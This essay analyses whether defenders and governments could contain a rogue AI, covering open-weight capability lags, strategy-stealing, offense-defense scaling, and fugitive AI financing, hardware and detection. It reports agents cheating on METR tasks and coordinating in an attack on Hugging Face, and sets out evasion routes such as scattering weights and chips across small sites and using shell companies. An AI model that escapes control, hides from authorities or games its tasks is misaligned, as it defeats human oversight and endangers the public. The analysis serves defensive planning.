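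For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that test as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to plan a long task.

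One way to see what a lag is worth is to assume that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need, doubles at a steady rate. The defenders' advantage is then

2^(lag / doubling time).

| Lag | Advantage if task length doubles every 4 months | Advantage if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 1.8 |
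| 12 months | 8.0 | 2.8 |

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, and the defenders' AI can do tasks that take a person ten hours, a rogue AI four months behind could do five-hour tasks, and one seven months behind could do three-hour tasks. The last row is roughly the worst case for a rogue AI confined to home computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the best models within a year.

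This is an illustration, and nobody has measured the advantage. The doubling time is uncertain. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated it at about eight months for hacking tasks. Also, a model that can handle tasks twice as long is not twice as likely to win a fight.

These estimates may understate the lag. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so Epoch AI can't count them. In October, it estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on hacking.

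The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, CAISI and AISI later found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had overtaken GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

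### What defenders can do with a head start

A lead of a few months, which AISI calls "preparation time", protects computers only if defenders use it to make break-ins harder. If breaking into a hospital's computers takes five hours of skilled work, an AI that can do that much may get in, even if the best model can do much more.

In April 2026, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found through early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the rapid improvement in finding vulnerabilities partly to better models and partly to better methods of directing them and filtering out false reports. An attacker who got a similar model six months later could not have exploited those flaws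 on computers that had installed the update.

But Firefox's code is public, so a fix can appear in the code before users receive it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from the victim. A model that trails by half a year may be too weak to find a flaw but strong enough to exploit one that the defenders' fix has just revealed.

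Weaker models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help when success depends partly on luck, but not when the model can't do a step at all, and V4-Pro didn't get as far as Opus.

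Defenders also have to be able to use their advantage. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system which stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the French non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's claim fits a company with its own security engineers better than it fits a hospital.

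### Facing a copy of the best model

If the rogue AI is as capable as the defenders' best system, the defenders have to win through numbers and resources. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), set out an argument that they could. The name comes from game theory. In some games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it too.

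Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Divide the people into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with about as much as the AI, and people together would keep about 99% of the influence. Each group needs a strategy as good as the AI's, but it can be a different one. The influence also has to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it.

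Most of Christiano's post is about how the assumption could fail, and he did not claim that it was true. If people can't align their own AI, it will serve them less well than the rogue AI serves itself. People also need air and food, and a machine could survive a war or epidemic that killed them. The rogue AI might persuade people to act against their own interests when they had no comparable way to persuade it. It might be more willing than people to risk a catastrophe. Its copies might coordinate more easily than 99 groups of people would. People also want to spend some of their resources on living well now, while the AI could invest everything.

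Some of these failures are much worse than others. If people consume more and invest less, they lose influence slowly and have time to notice. But they can't copy a strategy that kills them at once. A majority could in principle strike first, but it would have to know that the rogue AI existed and where it was. The argument therefore applies best to a long competition in which neither side can destroy the other.

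In a comment on Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai also objected that an AI that respects people's decisions will inherit their mistakes, including their failure to use a subtle strategy because they don't understand it well enough. Christiano replied that people could give the AI a broad instruction, such as to acquire influence they could use later, and leave the details to it. This requires a great deal of trust in the AI.

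The argument also assumes that the loyal side is the majority. If one copy of the best model goes rogue because of its instructions, the other copies may still be on the defenders' side, but if the cause is a flaw in its training, the defenders' copies have the same flaw. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no smarter than people could still defeat humanity if they came to outnumber people and coordinated against them. People would then be a minority trying to use a majority's strategy.

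### Could good AI be held back?

Byrnes discusses artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He expects good AGIs to fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios because attack is often easier than defence, people won't trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and defenders lack resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. The remedies he thinks might work are extreme, and he considers them all unlikely. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building an AGI, rely on a friendly AGI that no longer accepts correction from them, or build an enormous defence system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe.

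The problem of trust is probably the hardest to avoid. An AI that needs a person's approval for each step will be slower than one that doesn't, but without that approval, people have to trust the AI not to go rogue itself. Defenders also have to obey the law. A security company that finds a rogue copy on a stranger's computer normally can't break in to delete it, and there are good reasons for this. In August 2003, somebody released a worm called Welchia that broke into Windows computers, removed a harmful worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia's traffic then clogged many networks, including the US Navy's.

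Obeying the law has advantages too. Defenders can openly hire people, rent compute and share information with the police, while a rogue AI has to hide or pretend to be somebody else. In a long campaign, these advantages may matter more than the rogue AI's freedom to break into computers, but they help less against an attack that is over in an hour.

### Does the attacker's advantage last?

Attack may be easier than defence at one level of investment and harder at another. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that in some kinds of conflict, when both sides invest more, this first helps the attacker and later the defender. If two small armies face each other across a long border, the attacker can march through the gaps, but once both armies are large enough, the defender can cover the whole border. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect something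 similar when both sides get better at finding software flaws.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws. The defender searches first and fixes whatever it finds, and then the attacker searches. Each side has the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw, independently of the other. The chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw the defender missed is

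1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *p*)]^10.

When both sides search badly, with *p* at 5%, the attacker succeeds about 39% of the time. When *p* is 50%, it succeeds 94% of the time, because it finds many flaws and the defender has missed half of them. When *p* is 99%, its chance falls to about 10%. So better AI could make computers much less safe for a while and then safer than before, even if both sides always had equally good models.

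Defenders would benefit here if the attacker were a copy of their own model. Two copies given the same program would probably find many of the same flaws, so an attacker searching second would find fewer new ones than the formula implies. Although this shared training makes the defenders' AI less trustworthy, it also makes the attacker's discoveries easier to anticipate.

The calculation favors defenders in other ways too. It assumes that they fix every flaw they find before the attacker searches, but the PHP repairs and the Firefox attacks contradict this. It also assumes that no new flaws appear, but programmers add them all the time. And it may not apply outside software. If AI made it easier to design pathogens, defenders could not protect eight billion people by sending out an update, as they can with software.

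### Can a fugitive keep up with the laboratories?

A stolen copy of the best model would soon fall behind newer models. If the length of tasks that the best models can complete doubled every four months, then after a year the newest models could complete tasks eight times as long as a copy that never improved. By then the copy would probably do better to replace itself with a newer open-weight model. To keep up with the leading companies, it would have to do its own research with whatever compute it could rent or steal.

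Segerie argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (May 2024) that an AI able to spread and adapt outside human control would be past the point of no return, because people couldn't delete every copy and selection would favour the copies best at surviving. He gave a 60% chance that such an AI, if it could also hide and resist shutdown, would lead to a gradual, irreversible loss of control.

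Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, disagreed in the discussion that followed. He argued that a fugitive AI would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories, with far less compute, while constantly evading people trying to shut it down. If it grew enough to spend large sums of money, it would attract police attention. Ngo compared worrying about fugitives to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China race to build something far worse. He was more concerned about the millions of models that companies would deliberately put to work on sensitive tasks, including AI research.

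Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt, who two years later helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, thought Ngo was partly right. Wijk agreed that rogue agents would be unlikely to compete with companies that had many more GPUs. But he thought agents of roughly human ability, split into dozens or hundreds of separate groups, might be very hard to eliminate. Greenblatt worried mainly that if people decided to slow AI development down, rogue AIs would not slow down too and might catch up. He guessed that powerful rogue AIs could make a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Ngo answered that a world able to coordinate on such a slowdown could also restrict the rogue AIs' compute.

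Wijk also roughly estimated how much hardware a fugitive AI might need. He thought a future model with ten trillion parameters could probably just about run on 20 servers with eight H100 GPUs each, linked by an ordinary data-centre connection. It would produce perhaps 15,000 tokens a second, enough for 500 copies writing 30 tokens a second each. A botnet of two million TV boxes would have only about a quarter as much computing power as those 160 GPUs, and a leading AI company has many thousands of times as much.

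Ngo's argument about keeping up is convincing unless the rogue AI can steal compute on a huge scale. But 500 copies of a recent model could do a lot of damage without ever catching up with a laboratory, as the 700 agents did in the Hugging Face attack. Containment would not necessarily have failed if Wijk's separate groups survived, as long as they stayed few and did limited harm.

### Better than anything defenders trust

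The defenders' AI could be weaker than the rogue AI for two reasons. One company might make a sudden advance and lose control of the new model before anyone else had one as capable. Or people might discover a dangerous flaw in all the newest models and fall back on older ones. If the models they still trusted were six months old, the rogue AI would have the 2.8-fold advantage shown in the table.

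The containment of crime and disease gives us no evidence about how a defence would do against an attacker that plans better than the defenders. Criminals have sometimes outgunned or corrupted the police, but both are human, with about the same range of intelligence, and no gang has ever been able to out-think every detective, judge and general in the country. Pathogens do get past immune systems, and the chytrid fungus wiped out whole populations of frogs, but no pathogen can study its host's defences and plan around them. Both kinds of containment developed against attackers with much less ability to plan than a highly capable AI would have.

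Strategy-stealing, in which defenders copy a rogue AI's strategies, gives no reassurance here either. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives two reasons it might fail, and both apply. People can't use a strategy they can't conceive of, and even one they understand may need abilities they lack, such as running thousands of coordinated copies of themselves. An investor who owns 90% of the market can't expect to keep that share if a rival trades in ways the investor can't understand or carry out.

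The attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing to a test so far. Most of the attackers were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model, while The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face locked the agents out even though its model was probably weaker. But most of the agents had already stopped, apparently for other reasons, and they had not been seeking lasting control of the servers. An AI seeking such control might have prepared other ways back in.

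A less capable defender can sometimes still win. A guard can hold a cleverer prisoner if the door is locked and the guard has the only key. For an AI, the closest equivalent to the locked door is control of the computers it runs on.

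## Can governments find and shut down a rogue AI by force?

Every running copy of an AI needs a computer that sits in a building and draws electricity. Police can't jail the program, but a government can seize the computer, cut its power or network connection, freeze the bank account used to pay for it and arrest the people who maintain it. States already have a monopoly on force within their borders, so they can do all of this there once they know where to look.

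The weights are harder to deal with, because one surviving copy is enough to restart the AI. If a rogue AI has stored its weights in 100 places and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one, the chance that they find them all is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. But a stored file does nothing until a person or program loads it onto suitable hardware, so a raid that misses a few files still delays the AI's recovery. If the raid removes 99% of the running copies, a population that doubles every three days recovers in about 20 days, while one that doubles every year needs nearly seven years.

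Governments also have to establish that a rogue AI exists. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US Federal Aviation Administration. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a technology contact thought superintelligence could be responsible. Mullin himself was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks, and the explanations so far include a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. Shutting down data centres because of that rumour would have caused a worse outage with no benefit.

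### How a rogue AI could pay for its computers

In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes. It considers AI agents that no human controls, and that earn money, buy compute with it and hide from the authorities. The three found no decisive barrier to these agents multiplying into a large population. One possible source of income was business email compromise, in which a scammer poses as a supplier or manager to persuade a company's staff to send money. METR estimated that agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

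If an H100 GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, $200 million a year would rent about 11,400 of them. Wijk's rough figures for a very large future model put 500 copies on 160 GPUs, so 11,400 GPUs could run about 36,000 copies. METR thought agents could probably use shell companies to get past basic identity checks. Agents could also buy gaming GPUs, which METR estimated made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running AI models.

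METR also consulted specialists and concluded that it would be impractical for the authorities to find most of these machines if the agents spread them over many small sites and competently used known methods of staying anonymous. Electricity use might not reveal the sites. With cooling, 11,400 H100s need about 16 megawatts, which is conspicuous in one place, but 100 sites would each use only 160 kilowatts, less than many large supermarkets.

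Whether governments can find the agents depends a lot on how competent the agents are, though. A hundred sites need landlords, deliveries and internet contracts, and a mistake with any of these could expose them. The founder of Silk Road gave himself away with one careless post. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes also disagreed about how large a rogue population would become.

METR gave the threat lower priority than others. Wijk had already agreed with Ngo that escaped AIs were unlikely to keep up with the leading companies. A model capable of all this might also be more dangerous inside the company that built it, where it would not have to earn or steal its compute. METR has since examined whether AI systems could start rogue deployments inside AI companies, in a report described in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. It found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. METR's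 *Progress Report* (2025) set the broader aim of assessing the near-term risk of losing control of AI across the industry.

Since 2024, the hacking in METR's scenario has become much more realistic. In *AI Replication* (October 2024), the security researcher Rohlf called autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no existing model could exploit security flaws well enough in real time. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an experimental worm spread through a laboratory network by itself.

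There is less evidence that an AI could support itself financially. Rohlf thought freelance work and rewards for reporting software flaws could cover an agent's running costs, though probably not the cost of training a new model. But Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed to get any money when it needed to pay for a phone number.

### Tracking chips and guarding weights

Investigators could find a rogue AI more easily if they already knew where the powerful chips were. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Only a few companies can make these chips, and large data centres hold most of them, so they are easier to track than a file of weights, which anyone can copy. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would check the chips against the records.

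The chips could also report their own location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a computer at a known place limits how far away it can be. If the reply arrives through optical fibre within a millisecond, the chip is no more than about 100 kilometres away. Several such measurements could locate the chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to identify the country but not the building.

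Another proposal, more useful against a rogue AI, is to make chips need regular cryptographic permission to keep working. The authorities could then disable a stolen chip without finding it. Chips might also connect only to others on an approved list, which would make it harder to combine many small purchases into one powerful cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to reduce smuggling but not stop it completely. The permission system would also be a tempting target, since a rogue AI that stole its keys could keep its own chips running.

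Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI companies to protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. They think keeping out a superpower's spies is implausible, partly because the security required would make American companies lose many of the foreign researchers they rely on. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends better protection for weights. These protections don't help with open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights.

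Chip controls would do little against a small model spread over TV boxes, because these contain no advanced AI chips and no government could license every television. But a rogue AI confined to such devices would have very little compute, and the controls could make it harder for the AI to move to better hardware.

Gaming GPUs are a bigger gap, because anyone can buy them in shops and they are far more powerful than TV boxes. Small models also keep improving, so a rogue AI could do more each year even if chip controls kept its compute constant.

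### Switching off a data centre

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI, even if it were running in a known data centre. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials could identify. If the company refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts.

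Even with a court order, cutting a data centre off from the grid might not shut it down, because data centres have backup power. In two recent cases, they kept running after losing their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues add that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

A court might also be too slow. OpenAI's agents needed less than a day to start running commands on Hugging Face's servers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidents, so that nobody has to approve the shutdown first. For an AI that resists, it proposes gradually stronger measures. Such escalation often makes a gang give up, but a rogue AI might treat the first mild measure as a warning to copy its weights elsewhere.

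### Measures of last resort

If a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity, governments might consider far more destructive measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer thinks local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, would probably be better where officials can identify specific targets.

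The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that causes high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. A pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The effect on computers is hard to predict, since a windowless building with metal walls can weaken the pulse tenfold. Long power lines are more exposed, so people could lose the electricity and communications they need to fight the AI while the AI's computers survive. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

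Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but it would still severely disrupt banks, public safety and much else. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The largest network providers could stop announcing the routes that data should take. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but many of these providers are outside the United States.
- The operators of the 13 root servers, which help computers translate website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators are American. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
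- Governments could disconnect the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, where networks meet, and important groups of undersea cables. This would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would still carry some.

None of these would remove the AI. People would still have to find and delete its copies, and organize the search without the internet.

Vermeer's third measure is to release other programs against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. The hunter/killer could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scavenge for compute, but the restrictions keeping it under human control might also make it too weak to win. These programs would probably do less damage than the other two measures, though they could clog networks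 as the Welchia worm did. Vermeer thinks they are also more likely to work, but nobody has built them yet.

He concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, so governments should focus on prevention and agree in advance on a joint response. Preparation has begun on a small scale. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

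### Countries that won't cooperate

Governments may not all want the same AI shut down. In *AI 2027*, Ånestrand (2025) imagines that some countries make it a crime to pay rogue AIs while others welcome the extra labour. Governments in the story can't remove every copy without closing most data centres, so they pursue the most harmful ones first. Cloud companies have to check their customers' identities, but the AIs get round the checks by hacking or by paying, persuading or threatening people.

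One cloud provider in the story discovers a rogue AI on its computers and sells the AI's weights instead of reporting it, because the authorities would probably confiscate the provider's property without compensation. The story is fiction, and nobody has reported anything like the 100,000 rogue copies it depicts in November 2026. But the provider's motive is believable, and governments could weaken it by compensating companies that report rogue AIs.

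One state could also use force against a data centre in another. Hendrycks and colleagues expect powerful states to deter each other from pursuing dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, which could range from cyberattacks on cooling systems to missile strikes. This might work against a large project in a known place, but it would be much less useful against copies of an AI scattered over thousands of rented machines. An attack on a nuclear-armed country could also start a war.

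Some people hope that rival governments will cooperate out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials, because both countries were safer if nobody stole them. A rogue AI that could attack anyone would give governments a similar reason to help each other. But a government that expected to benefit from the AI might protect it, as Russia has protected some ransomware criminals.

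### Would punishment deter an AI?

Rohlf doubts that the threat of arrest would deter AI agents. "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers," he writes. This goes a little too far, since an agent with a goal loses something if a shutdown keeps it from reaching that goal. But some of OpenAI's agents risked their own runs to help the others, so a threat to delete one copy may have little effect when the rest can continue its work.

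Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that threatening to switch off or retrain a misaligned AI would do little to deter it from breaking the law, because it already expects its owner to do one or the other. They also argue that people and advanced AI systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does.

For example, suppose each side gets 3 points if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more points by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 point each, although both would have preferred peace.

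Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. An AI might sell people a cure for a disease in exchange for compute to use for its own goals. Both sides would benefit, and either would lose all future trade by destroying the other. If that trade adds 4 points for each side, each gets 7 from peace and still gets 5 from a successful attack. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, so in this example trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

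They think a right not to be shut down arbitrarily would not be enough by itself, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and any benefit to one side would come at the other's expense.

Courts could also seize an AI's property, much as they can seize the PCC's petrol stations. But a court would have to decide whether a thousand copies with the same weights were one owner or a thousand, and an AI with money could buy more compute. Salib and Goldstein accept that conflict could still break out, and they see these rights as a necessary first step towards giving AIs legal duties. The proposal is better suited to an AI that has not yet gone rogue than to one that already supports itself by theft.

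### What AI still needs from people

Trade also requires people to have something that AI needs. At present, AI needs people to make chips, run power plants and replace broken parts. Hardware fails often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, most of them from confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

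This dependence gives people an advantage, but mostly a slow one. If 9% of a rogue AI's GPUs failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still be running after seven years. Cutting off electricity would work much faster, but hospitals and water systems need it too. A rogue AI could also pay, deceive or threaten people into working for it, and a technician might not know who had ordered the repair.

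Dependence on human society gives a rogue AI that plans ahead a reason not to destroy it too early, much as most gangs have a reason not to destroy the state.

Robots could eventually end this dependence. Several technology companies are developing humanoid robots for factories and homes, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI could hack these robots to act in the physical world. But to manage without people, an AI would need enough robots to repair data centres, power plants and each other, and to make new chips and robots and the machines that produce them.

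People could lose their advantage sooner by becoming too dependent on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies and armies handing over more and more decisions to keep up with their competitors, until people have lost the skills to make those decisions themselves and can no longer do without the AI. Governments could look for early signs of this by having hospitals, power companies and armies practise working without AI.
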